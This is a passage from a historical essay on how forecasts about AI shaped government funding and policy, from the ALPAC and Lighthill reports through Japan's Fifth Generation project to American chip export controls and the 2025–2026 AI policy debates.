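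But the cuts had started before the report. Nelson reported that the sponsors had been losing confidence and reducing funds for four or five years. By the committee's figures, Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, rose to about $2 million in 1964 and dropped to $680,000 in 1965. The Georgetown University project, which the committee criticised most directly, had received no funding after 1963, according to Hutchins. Lehmann's own group at the University of Texas continued until 1975. The report probably made an existing decline steeper and harder to reverse.

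Researchers objected at once. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, complained that the committee had not talked to his team, and predicted "freely usable" machine translation within four to five years. His prediction was wrong by decades, but he had a better point about users, since the committee had paid little attention to places that already relied on machine translation. At the Oak Ridge laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly used unedited machine translations, which cost as much as human ones but arrived much sooner.

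The committee was right about the methods. Troike thought its conclusion was not strictly justified but still called the cut timely, because the existing programs had largely exhausted what was then possible. Translation improved greatly only when programs began to learn from millions of sentences that people had already translated, an approach IBM researchers developed from the late 1980s.

The committee's forecast of demand was much worse. It considered only what American scientists and agencies wanted translated from Russian, and it dismissed a long queue for free translations because demand for almost any free commodity is "insatiable". Demand for free translation did turn out to be very large. The Air Force machine translated about 100,000 words a working day in 1964, and by 2016 Google's free service was translating more than 100 billion words a day.

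### Lighthill's survey

In Britain the Science Research Council paid for most academic AI research. Edinburgh, one of the two main centres, was pressing it to buy an expensive American computer. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council was worried about costs. In September 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, approached Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, about writing an independent report on the field. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) found that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, so he was less independent than he appeared.

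Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting about fifty people, and made clear that he was writing as a layman. The council published his survey with replies from four researchers as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), in *Lighthill Report*. He divided AI into three parts:

- Advanced automation meant machines for practical jobs, such as reading printed text.
- Computer studies of the nervous system served biology and psychology.
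- "Building robots" was his name for the work between them, which included programs that played chess, held conversations or moved blocks on a table.

Lighthill thought automation and brain studies had made respectable progress, but that work meant to connect the two had failed to do so. He expected AI to split up over the next 25 years, with each useful part joining the field that applied it. A general-purpose problem solver seemed to him "as remote as ever". Some scientists had written to him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, and he contrasted such predictions with the disappointments of the previous 25 years.

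Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has 30 choices at each step, looking six steps ahead means examining 30⁶, or 729 million, possibilities. A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two steps further in the same time. He argued that programs therefore worked only when people supplied detailed knowledge of one narrow subject, which meant that much of the intelligence was human.

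### The researchers' replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, answered that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years. They were looking for heuristics, rules of thumb that direct a program to promising possibilities, and nobody could yet know how well these would work. He wanted to rename the middle category "basic research", because it investigated how any intelligent behaviour is possible and supplied ideas and trained people to the other two. But he admitted that much British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, and advised against spending as much as £1 million immediately.

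The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham basically agreed with Lighthill, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh agreed with much of his criticism. Donald Michie, who led Edinburgh's robot research, disagreed. In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London, where Michie, the psychologist Richard Gregory and John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had given AI its name, argued with Lighthill about whether the general-purpose robot was a mirage. McCarthy maintained that AI was a basic science with its own problems, separate from its applications and the study of the brain. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objected that anyone who took Lighthill's three categories seriously would lose contact with most people in the field.

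| Lighthill's judgement in 1972 | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Searching every possibility is hopeless | True, and successful programs still avoid it |
| Programs need detailed human knowledge of one subject | Largely true for about forty years, until programs learned many subjects from large amounts of data |
| Programs that learn are not applicable to chess "at present" | Google DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself to play at superhuman strength in 2017 |
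| Machines cannot come close to reading handwriting | Banks used machines to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s |
| A highly general system that learns from a large store of knowledge is unrealistic in the 20th century | True |

Lighthill judged the timing of progress in AI more accurately than the enthusiasts who wrote to him. But he was wrong to conclude that researchers should give up the search for general methods because hand-written knowledge had failed to generalise. Sutherland was right that it was still an open question whether such methods could be found. AI systems now translate, converse on almost any subject and prove new mathematical theorems, far beyond anything ALPAC or Lighthill thought within reach.

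Lighthill gave no costed recommendations, so the evidence about British funding consists mostly of testimony. Editors who later put the symposium online wrote that his survey caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI, including at the council, for almost a decade. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill argued instead that his report had helped Edinburgh's AI work to flourish by allowing the university to move Michie "to the sidelines". Edinburgh's researchers had certainly been quarrelling, and Michie had made enemies, so it is hard to separate the effect of the forecast from that of local politics.

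### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign experts to Tokyo to hear its plan for a "fifth generation" of computers. These computers would use many processors at once and reason from stored knowledge instead of just doing arithmetic. The planners hoped for 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second, compared with at most about 100,000 on existing machines. They also wanted the computers to converse in ordinary language and to translate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, leaving the rest to people. The ten-year project began in 1982.

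One of the foreign guests was Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned that Japan could take over the computer industry and called for an American national effort. Feigenbaum knew the subject as well as anyone, but he had also co-founded companies that sold expert systems, so he stood to gain if Americans believed him.

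The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) attributes most federal support for AI to the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and other units of the Defense Department. *Strategic Computing* (2002), by the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, explains that Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, already wanted a large programme, and that DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, used the Japanese challenge to sell it to Congress. In October 1983 DARPA announced its Strategic Computing Initiative, on which it planned to spend $600 million in the first five years. DARPA promised the Army a vehicle that could drive itself, the Air Force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy a system to help manage battles.

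At the same time, a British delegation returned from Tokyo alarmed, and the government asked John Alvey of British Telecom to chair a committee, which reported in September 1982. The following year Margaret Thatcher's government approved a five-year programme of £350 million, of which it would pay £200 million and industry the rest. AI was only one part of the programme, along with chips, software engineering and easier ways to use computers, but it now had a place in a national plan, a decade after Sutherland had thought £1 million too much to spend at once.

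| Programme | Money | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–92 | About 54 billion yen (roughly $400 million) | Parallel machines that reached about the lower end of the speed target, but no general conversation or translation |
| Strategic Computing, US, 1983–93 | About $1 billion | A vehicle that followed roads slowly, a planning system the Pacific Fleet used, and faster parallel computers, but no general machine intelligence |
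| Alvey, Britain, 1983–88 | £350 million planned, £200 million of it public | Closer links between companies and universities, but few commercial products |

In 1992 *The New York Times* reported that the Japanese project had missed many of its goals and that Japan's computer industry did not want the technology. Ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few customers needed special machines for logic. The American vehicle covered about a kilometre of road at three kilometres an hour in 1985 and later reached about 20 kilometres an hour, but DARPA stopped developing it before the end of the decade.

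### Why a rival's plan persuades

Congress and the British cabinet could not judge whether a machine built for logic would learn to converse, but they could understand that Japan had a ministry, a budget and a ten-year plan. A politician who doubted the technology could also support a programme as insurance, because he would look foolish if Japan succeeded and he had done nothing. Leaders therefore need less technical knowledge or conviction to act on a forecast about a rival than on one about the technology itself, and they have more reason to fear ignoring the forecast about the rival.

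It leaves out the harder question of whether the rival's plan will work. Americans had treated estimates of Soviet missile production capacity as predictions of how many missiles the Soviets would build, and in the 1980s many people treated Japan's hopes as a timetable for what it would achieve. Some early Western accounts put the Japanese budget at about $850 million, assuming that companies would match the government's money, but the companies did not.

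In his 1972 survey, Lighthill cited a £40 million research programme that Japan had announced on automating factory assembly as a sensible model of narrow, practical research. By 1981 Japanese firms had won much of the American car market and most of the world market for the newest memory chips, so another Japanese plan looked far more threatening.

Companies had also started to buy expert systems, American defence spending was rising fast, and British electronics firms welcomed the subsidy. Needham had agreed with Lighthill in 1973, but in October 1982 he and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer wrote a report recommending a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh. Lighthill, who had not changed his mind, complained that the proposals would let AI dabble in the neurosciences at the expense of British industry. The Japanese plan probably explains the speed and scale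 of the new programmes better than it explains the renewed interest in AI.

### The cost of each mistake

When a government deprives a field of funding, it loses people as well as results. Sutherland warned in 1972 that without basic research Britain would have too few trained AI researchers, and the Alvey programme later struggled to find enough. Hutchins blames ALPAC for reinforcing an insularity that damaged American work on many languages while Europe and Japan carried on. He writes in *Machine Translation* that the field revived in the 1980s. These losses are hard to measure because nobody can know what the missing students would have discovered.

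Critics counted the money spent on missed aims, which is much easier to count than the benefits, but some of it paid for work that turned out to matter. Strategic Computing helped pay for a self-driving van at Carnegie Mellon University, where in 1989 the researcher Dean Pomerleau taught a small neural network to steer by watching how a person drove. The programme's planners had bet mainly on rules written by experts, while most modern AI learns from examples, as Pomerleau's network did.

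## AGI timelines and American chip controls, 2018 to January 2025

The neural networks that DARPA's planners had mostly passed over in the 1980s became the leading approach to AI in the 2010s. By 2020 some researchers thought these systems would improve predictably as companies used more compute to train them. Several people who believed this joined President Joe Biden's White House in 2021, and in October 2022 the United States barred companies from selling their best AI chips to China. One of them, Ben Buchanan, also came to expect something close to AGI within a few years. The belief about compute probably shaped the 2022 controls more than any prediction of when AGI would arrive, though such predictions seem to have mattered more to later measures.

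### The compute argument

CSET (2020), a research centre at Georgetown University, summed up modern AI as machine learning systems that use computing power to run algorithms that learn from data. A government that wants to hold back a rival could in principle restrict any of the three. But algorithms and data are information, which people can copy, and researchers publish much of what they discover. Chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and the manufacturer depends on machines from a single Dutch firm. CSET concluded in another brief that the United States and its allies had "significant leverage" over this supply chain.

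Much of the evidence that compute mattered came from experiments at the AI company OpenAI. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and others there published a paper on "scaling laws". They trained language models of many sizes and found that the error in predicting the next piece of text fell along a smooth curve as they added compute. When OpenAI released GPT-3, a much larger model, that May, its researchers reported that error was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.048. At that rate, ten times as much compute cuts the error by about 10%, and a hundred times as much cuts it by about 20%. These improvements were expensive, but the curve showed little sign of flattening, and small drops in error came with large gains in what the models could do.

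The curve does not give a date for AGI, because nobody knows how small the error must be before a model can do a scientist's job. Anyone who wants a timeline has to guess that threshold and how quickly companies will increase their spending.

Ben Buchanan, then a Georgetown professor who had written two books on hacking, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 that Washington should worry less about data and more about compute. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he recalls that the scaling results of 2018 to 2020 had convinced him that AI would matter to international affairs and that computing power was "the fulcrum". He concedes that he could not have proved this to anyone in 2021.

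### A commission with the same evidence

Not everyone who studied AI for the government agreed. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of the commission's March 2021 report, called talent the most essential requirement for AI. The commissioners wrote that forecasting AI "is difficult" and gave no date for AGI. They cited GPT-3 as a breakthrough that few people would have predicted five years earlier.

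NSCAI's *Technology Protection* recommended working with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China the most advanced chipmaking machines. For AI chips themselves, it proposed only controls on particular uses, to keep American products from contributing to human rights abuses. NSCAI's *The Final Report* set a goal of keeping the United States at least two generations ahead of China in chips.

The commissioners worried about China's military and wanted an American lead, as Biden's officials later did. But they did not think compute mattered most, and they did not propose a general ban on selling AI chips to China. This comparison is probably the best evidence that the compute argument changed policy. It is imperfect because 19 months passed between the report and the controls, and Russia invaded Ukraine during that time.

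### A small group in the White House

Buchanan names four colleagues who shared his conviction when they arrived in 2021: Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins. Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan had all worked at CSET, so their agreement was weaker evidence than three independent opinions would have been. The group could reach the president through Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who in Buchanan's words gave them "a lot of rope" while most of the White House was busy with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. In a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Sullivan recalls that early demonstrations of AI impressed him in a way that descriptions had not.

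Buchanan thinks he was useful because he understood AI well enough to explain it to Biden, Sullivan and others who had many other issues to manage. He does not claim to have known more about it than anyone else.

Other agencies also had to agree, so persuading Sullivan was not enough. At one meeting an official told Buchanan, "you've worked out the theory, but what we're doing here is practice." Buchanan thinks some of the delay was justified, since the policy would hurt a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars and cut off an important technology from China, which he described as the world's largest country by population.

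On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan announced that the United States was giving up its "sliding scale" policy of trying to stay a couple of generations ahead. For advanced logic and memory chips, he wanted "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*).

Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department issued the controls, which the National Academies later called "broad and novel". Companies now needed a licence to sell China chips above certain limits on processing speed and on the speed of data exchange between chips, and they could expect the department to refuse it. The limits also applied to chips that foreign factories made with American technology. Other rules restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China and stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced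 chips.

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower connections, which the rules allowed. In October 2023 the department closed this gap by dropping the connection limit and adding a limit on processing power per unit of chip area. The group could be right that compute was important and still choose the wrong limit. Buchanan says he would have used the new limit from the start, and would have restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, much sooner.

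### Why a date matters

Export controls do some harm whether or not anyone develops AGI. American firms lose sales, relations with the rival get worse, and the rival has more reason to build its own chips. The largest possible gain depends on whether AGI arrives before the rival can make the chips itself. If it does, the controls may determine which country has AGI first. If it doesn't, most of that gain disappears.

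Suppose the controls yield a net gain of 3 units if AGI arrives before the rival can make its own chips and a net loss of 1 unit otherwise. If p is the chance of an early arrival, the expected value is 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1, which is positive only when p is above 1/4. An adviser who puts p at 60% expects a gain of 1.4 units and recommends the controls, while one who puts it at 10% expects a loss of 0.6 units and opposes them. The two may agree completely about what AGI would be worth and how much the lost trade would hurt.

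The threshold depends on the size of the loss, as the table shows.

| Result if AGI comes first | Result if the rival's chips come first | Controls pay if the chance of early AGI is |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 3 | Lose 3 | Above 50% |
| Gain 3 | Lose 1 | Above 25% |
| Gain 3 | Lose 0.5 | Above about 14% |
| Gain 3 | Gain 0.5 | Anything at all |

The chance p also combines a forecast of when AGI will arrive with a forecast of how long the rival will need to make its own chips. Suppose an adviser gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years and a 40% chance within ten. Then p is below the 25% threshold if the rival needs five years and above it if the rival needs ten. A chip engineer's forecast can therefore matter as much as an AI researcher's.

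Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Sullivan for The Cognitive Revolution, reasoned in much the same way. He expected the controls to limit China if AGI arrived on the timeline predicted by *AI 2027* or by Amodei, who had by then left OpenAI to run Anthropic. He was less sure if AGI had not arrived by 2030, because he didn't doubt that China could build a chip industry in five years, and he thought the controls might even speed that up. Sullivan (2026) replies in *The Tech High Ground* that Chinese leaders had made a domestic chip industry a top priority before anyone contemplated the controls.

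Sullivan told Labenz that AGI within a couple of years was a "distinct possibility" to plan for, but not a certainty by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. He had consulted the heads of the leading AI companies as well as sceptics, investors and academics, and found very able people on both sides. A leader in this position does not have to decide which experts are right, only whether AGI is likely enough to justify the controls, and a distinct possibility is enough if the controls' downsides are modest.

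### Would the controls have happened anyway?

Buchanan would put the controls in the last row of the table. He told ChinaTalk that they "don't need AGI assumptions", that the government had justified them by the chips' uses in nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and that they were good policy even if AI progress had stalled.

Sullivan's statements support him. In his September 2022 speech, Sullivan said computing was driving military modernisation and economic growth, and he gave biotechnology and clean energy the same importance. He also pointed to the damage that technology restrictions had done to Russia's army that year, but did not mention AGI. In 2025 he described the original purpose of the chip controls as keeping an input for military advantage away from a serious competitor. The first Trump administration had already pressed the Dutch not to sell China their most advanced chipmaking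 machines, and had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from many foreign-made chips.

Public reasons are weak evidence of private ones, however. Officials choose arguments that will persuade other agencies, allies and courts, and in October 2022, before ChatGPT, an argument based on AGI would have persuaded few of them. The commission's report is better evidence, because it shows that concern about China's military could lead well-informed people to restrict chipmaking machines without restricting most sales of AI chips.

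It is harder to show that a short AGI timeline shaped the 2022 decision. The journalist Ezra Klein said in his interview with Buchanan, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (The Ezra Klein Show, March 2025), that people in AI companies and government who now expected AGI in two or three years had earlier thought it might take five to fifteen. Buchanan did not say in either interview what date he had in mind in 2022. If it was ten or more years away, AGI alone would have been a doubtful reason for the controls, because China would have had time to catch up.

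Lobbying is a poor explanation for the controls. Klein noted that the AI companies wanted them and the chip companies didn't. Nvidia, which stood to lose the most, opposed them unsuccessfully. Since leaving office, Buchanan has done some advising for Anthropic, one of the companies that favours the controls, so his recollections call for some care, though he published the compute argument in 2020, before Anthropic existed. The internal records that could show how much each reason counted will stay closed for years.

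### Compute becomes a legal threshold

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks after the controls. Sullivan used the phrase "small yard, high fence" to mean tightly controlling only a few sensitive technologies. He told Labenz that generative AI made officials "think differently about what exactly is inside the yard".

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had yet used that much compute. Officials had no reliable test for whether a model was dangerous, so they used compute as a stand-in, in line with the scaling laws. They relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, for legal authority. Buchanan says one chief executive estimated that complying would take one employee about a day a year. The government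 also set up an AI Safety Institute, whose testing was voluntary.

In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. It directed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the newest models much faster, promised companies help protecting their work from spies, and came with a list of forbidden uses. Sullivan's reason for faster adoption was that the United States led in building the best models but was behind in using them. Faster adoption would have been sensible even for a president who thought AGI was decades away, since analysts already had far more satellite images than they could examine.

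In the administration's last months, the Commerce Department also issued what Allen and Goldston (2025), in *U.S. Allies’ Export Controls*, count as four more far-reaching updates to the controls, beginning on 2 December 2024. The most ambitious was the January 2025 rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, which sorted countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely.
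- About 120 other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India, could buy only limited numbers through 2027, roughly 50,000 of the leading chips each, unless the buyer was a company that Washington had approved.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none.

China's military modernisation explains this rule less well than it explains the controls of 2022. The risk that smugglers would send some chips on to China is a weak reason to limit sales to Switzerland. The rule makes more sense if compute will soon determine which countries can build very powerful AI, because then it matters where the chips are, even among friendly countries. Sullivan later gave this kind of reason for limiting sales to the Gulf states. He wanted "the lion's share" of new computing capacity to be in the United States, and did not want companies to train their most advanced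 models in the Gulf.

The limits covered only the next three years. This is consistent with officials believing those years were critical, but a short first period is also normal for an untested rule. The next administration dropped the rule before its main requirements took effect.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The first recommendation the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made to Congress in November 2024 was a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before China. The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people at every kind of cognitive task (Rinko, 2024, *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems*). It wanted the government to sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give AI top priority for defence supplies.

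Critics, including the journalist Garrison Lovely, objected that the commission gave little evidence that China was racing towards AGI. The commission's report described a government that wanted to lead in AI, a much broader aim. In the 1980s, by contrast, Japan had announced its plan for intelligent computers.

Sullivan's 2026 article supports the critics. He argues that the technology contest with China has no finish line, and that China has been pursuing different goals, trying to control essential inputs and spread technology through its economy and armed forces. He says Chinese leaders do not think they need to lead in every advanced field. China could still be trying to build AGI. DeepSeek says AGI is its goal, and the government could support such work quietly, but a company's ambition is weak grounds for an American crash programme.

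The original Manhattan Project also began with fear of a rival, Germany, which turned out to have made little progress towards a bomb. Roosevelt's government paid for something no private company would have built, but by 2024 American companies were already spending enormous sums on AI, so it is unclear how much faster a government programme would have gone. It might also have persuaded Chinese leaders to start the race the commission feared.

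Buchanan agreed that the United States should stay ahead, but he wanted to use the lead differently. He told Klein that the controls could slow China and give the United States room to use its lead for safety and coordination, "and not rushing ahead". He had gone to Geneva for talks with Chinese officials about AI safety. Congress did not act on the commission's proposal before Biden left office.

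### Klein's question

Klein agreed that AGI was close, which made his criticism harder to dismiss. He said people kept telling him that perhaps the most transformative technology in history would arrive in two or three years, but that "things get a little hazy" when he asks what the government should do. Apart from the chip controls, Biden's officials had mostly asked companies to act voluntarily.

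Buchanan, a former adviser, was giving his own forecast, and it was more careful than the episode's title, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. He expected extraordinarily capable systems, quite likely during Donald Trump's second term, but he disliked the term AGI and was not sure they would quite meet the usual definition within four years.

He defended the record by arguing that officials should understand what a policy will do before they adopt it. He saw no contradiction in expecting a technology soon without having a "14-point plan" for 2027. Chip controls were unusual because they were useful early and in almost any future. The threshold example partly supports his argument. A rule for systems that nobody has seen could easily do more harm than good, so a leader needs to be more certain before imposing one.

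That argument does not cover planning, which takes little effort and can be dropped if the forecast is wrong. Klein asked Buchanan why the White House had no ideas ready in case AI put large numbers of people out of work. Buchanan said officials had talked to economists, but knew that the problem would not arrive during Biden's term and that any serious response would need Congress, so it was "more of an intellectual exercise than it was a policy exercise". Klein answered that policies begin as intellectual exercises, and Buchanan thought that was fair. Buchanan has since told ChinaTalk that the controls only buy time and that a country that wastes the time gets "zero points", so by his own reasoning the lack of plans was serious.

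The contrast between chips and jobs suggests that political conditions help determine whether a forecast changes policy. The chip controls fitted a rivalry with China that both parties already took seriously, and the president could impose them without a new law. A plan for unemployed workers had neither advantage, and the job losses would come under another president. The White House was also slow to use AI itself. When Klein asked whether anyone had at least asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a list of options, Buchanan said they hadn't, because the government had yet to sort out its own use of AI.

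## American AI policy under changing advisers, 2025 and 2026

President Donald Trump's first advisers on AI thought people like Ben Buchanan had exaggerated how soon AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on the day he took office in January 2025. Fifteen months later, Anthropic released a model called Mythos to a few companies. It was so good at finding ways into computer systems that Trump's officials drafted a plan for pre-release review, in which the government tests a model before the company makes it widely available.

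Trump heard from several sets of advisers in 2025 and 2026, so the period comes close to the best test of an adviser's influence, which is to compare one president's decisions under different advisers. The test is imperfect because Trump chose the advisers and because AI changed at about the same time as they did.

| When | Who had access to Trump | What they said they believed | What had just happened | What the government did |
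|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–July 2025 | David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan and Michael Kratsios, his AI and science advisers | Fears about AI are exaggerated, and China is the main threat | Trump took office | Cancelled Biden's AI order and published the AI Action Plan |
| July–December 2025 | The same advisers, and Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | China should depend on American chips | Trade talks with China | Let Nvidia sell China better chips |
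| April–May 2026 | Scott Bessent, Treasury secretary, and Susie Wiles, chief of staff | Mythos could help hackers attack banks | Anthropic gave a few companies access to Mythos | Drafted an order for voluntary review |
| 20–21 May 2026 | Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg | Review would slow American companies | They spoke to Trump before the signing | Postponed the order |
| June 2026 | Bessent and Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Some models need government checks | Amazon raised concerns about Anthropic | Signed a weaker order, then put export controls on Anthropic |
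| September 2026 | Sacks and Huang; Bessent and Wiles | Sacks opposed a new regulator; Bessent and Wiles wanted some oversight | A former Anthropic researcher's warnings spread | Signed a voluntary accord with six companies |
| October 2026 | Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence, and his task force | Fixed rules would soon be out of date | Trump looked for a new AI "czar" | Gave the task force 120 days to report |
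| November–December 2026 | Stephen Miller, the new chief of staff, and Clayton | Trump accepted "guardrails" but opposed "robust regulation" | Republicans lost Congress, and Wiles left | Agreed dates for the accord's promises |

The orders, the companies' pledges and Trump's public remarks are documented, but most accounts of who phoned Trump and what his officials said about one another come from anonymous sources.

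### Advisers who doubted the forecasts

Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-hosts the technology podcast *All-In*, spent Trump's first year as "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Krishnan, another investor, advised on AI policy, and Kratsios ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a 2026 newsletter column, reports that Sacks accused a "doomer industrial complex" of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. Kratsios complained that international efforts to govern AI kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, was critical of these views, but the quotations are public.

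In August 2025 Sacks argued on the social network X that people who predicted a rapid take-off had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave the others behind, but that the best models from several companies were performing about equally well. Krishnan wrote the same month that the idea of imminent AGI had been a distraction. Sacks was right that no company had pulled far ahead, but companies can stay level while all of them speed up, so this was weak evidence about when AGI would arrive.

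Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of superhuman AI, came out in April, and in May Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. Nothing in the public record shows that the forecast changed a decision.

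### Deregulation and chip sales

The policies of 2025 fitted the advisers' beliefs, but Trump had wanted the main one, repealing Biden's AI order, before he appointed them. The Republican platform promised the repeal in July 2024, and Trump appointed Sacks that December. Three days after revoking the order, Trump signed another that called for an AI action plan.

The AI Action Plan appeared in July 2025 with more than 90 measures, including faster permits for data centres and fewer federal rules. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, credits Krishnan with shaping it. The plan gave no date for AGI, but it directed the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to check advanced models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks. CAISI was Biden's AI Safety Institute until Lutnick renamed it a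 month before the plan appeared. Advisers who made fun of safety concerns had therefore kept a small, voluntary version of the testing system that officials would need nine months later.

Chip sales to China are a better test of the advisers' influence, because the policy changed while the advisers stayed. In April 2025 the government began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to satisfy Biden's rules. It reversed that decision in July, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, if the government received 25% of the revenue.

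Sacks argued that Chinese firms that could not buy American chips would help Huawei build a rival industry. His doubts about AGI made this argument easier to accept, since export controls lose most of their value if early AGI is unlikely. But he, Krishnan and Kratsios were in office for both the ban and its reversal, so their beliefs alone cannot explain the change. Nvidia had failed to persuade Biden, but its chief executive now had access to Trump. Lutnick said the July reversal was part of a trade deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets.

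By June 2026 Trump was also discussing government stakes in AI companies, an idea he described as almost "a partnership with the American public", according to ARY News' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position*.

### Mythos

Sacks left his post in late March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. A few weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos to only about 50 companies and organisations because the model could find and exploit software weaknesses well enough to help hackers attack banks or other critical infrastructure. An unnamed official told Politico that officials had known about the model since February, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn*.

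The model came from Anthropic, which the government was fighting in court. The company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" and Trump had told every agency to stop using its products. On 17 April, Wiles and Bessent nevertheless met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Axios' *Scoop* reported from unnamed sources that both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the meeting. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive".

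Bessent worried mainly about the financial system, which his department helps to protect. Axios later reported that Wiles was receptive to his concerns and helped to reopen contact with Anthropic. Neither had a background in computing, but they did not have to rely on a forecast, because Mythos existed and the National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. Trump's officials could ask their own experts to try the model, whereas Roosevelt in 1941 had only estimates of what a bomb might do.

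Wiles and Bessent had both been in their jobs since January 2025, and there is no public record of either pushing for pre-release review before Mythos. The same advisers changed their advice after Mythos, so the new evidence is the most likely cause. Sacks's departure from the White House weeks earlier may also have contributed, because he had been the main opponent of regulation there. But the British government's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly as capable as Mythos in its tests, so the evidence of danger did not depend on one company's account of its own product.

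Frazier (2026) acknowledges in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* that some security experts still thought the alarm was premature. Government officials argued about what a model could already do to a bank, and AGI timelines seem to have played little part in the debate.

On 5 May, Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to let about 70 more companies use Mythos. Officials were soon drafting an executive order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release.

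### The calls before the signing

*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the Commerce Department was trying to keep the job of running the tests while the intelligence agencies tried to take it. Kevin Hassett, who directed the National Economic Council, publicly suggested that the government might license AI models as it approves drugs. Wiles rebuked him on social media, so even the officials who wanted some oversight disagreed about how much.

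Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives beside him. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for it. Sacks had attended official briefings that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. But between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump, who called off the ceremony while some guests were still travelling to Washington.

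Sacks reportedly told Trump that the companies were already letting the government test their models, and that the order might slow them down while they were only narrowly ahead of China. He also feared that voluntary testing would turn into licensing in practice, and that a later president could make it compulsory. Neither Bessent nor Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office Congress had created to coordinate this kind of policy, got any warning of the postponement.

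These details are less well supported than they appear from the number of articles. Kahn, Frazier and The Daily Beast all relied on Politico, which quoted unnamed officials. Some of those officials had worked on the order and had reason to blame someone else for its collapse. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* had its own unnamed sources for the conversations with Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg. Trump's on-the-record explanation is consistent with these accounts. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

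One of Axios's sources gave a simpler reason, that Trump "just hates regulation". That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why the ceremony was still going ahead the day before. The timing suggests that the calls were the reason.

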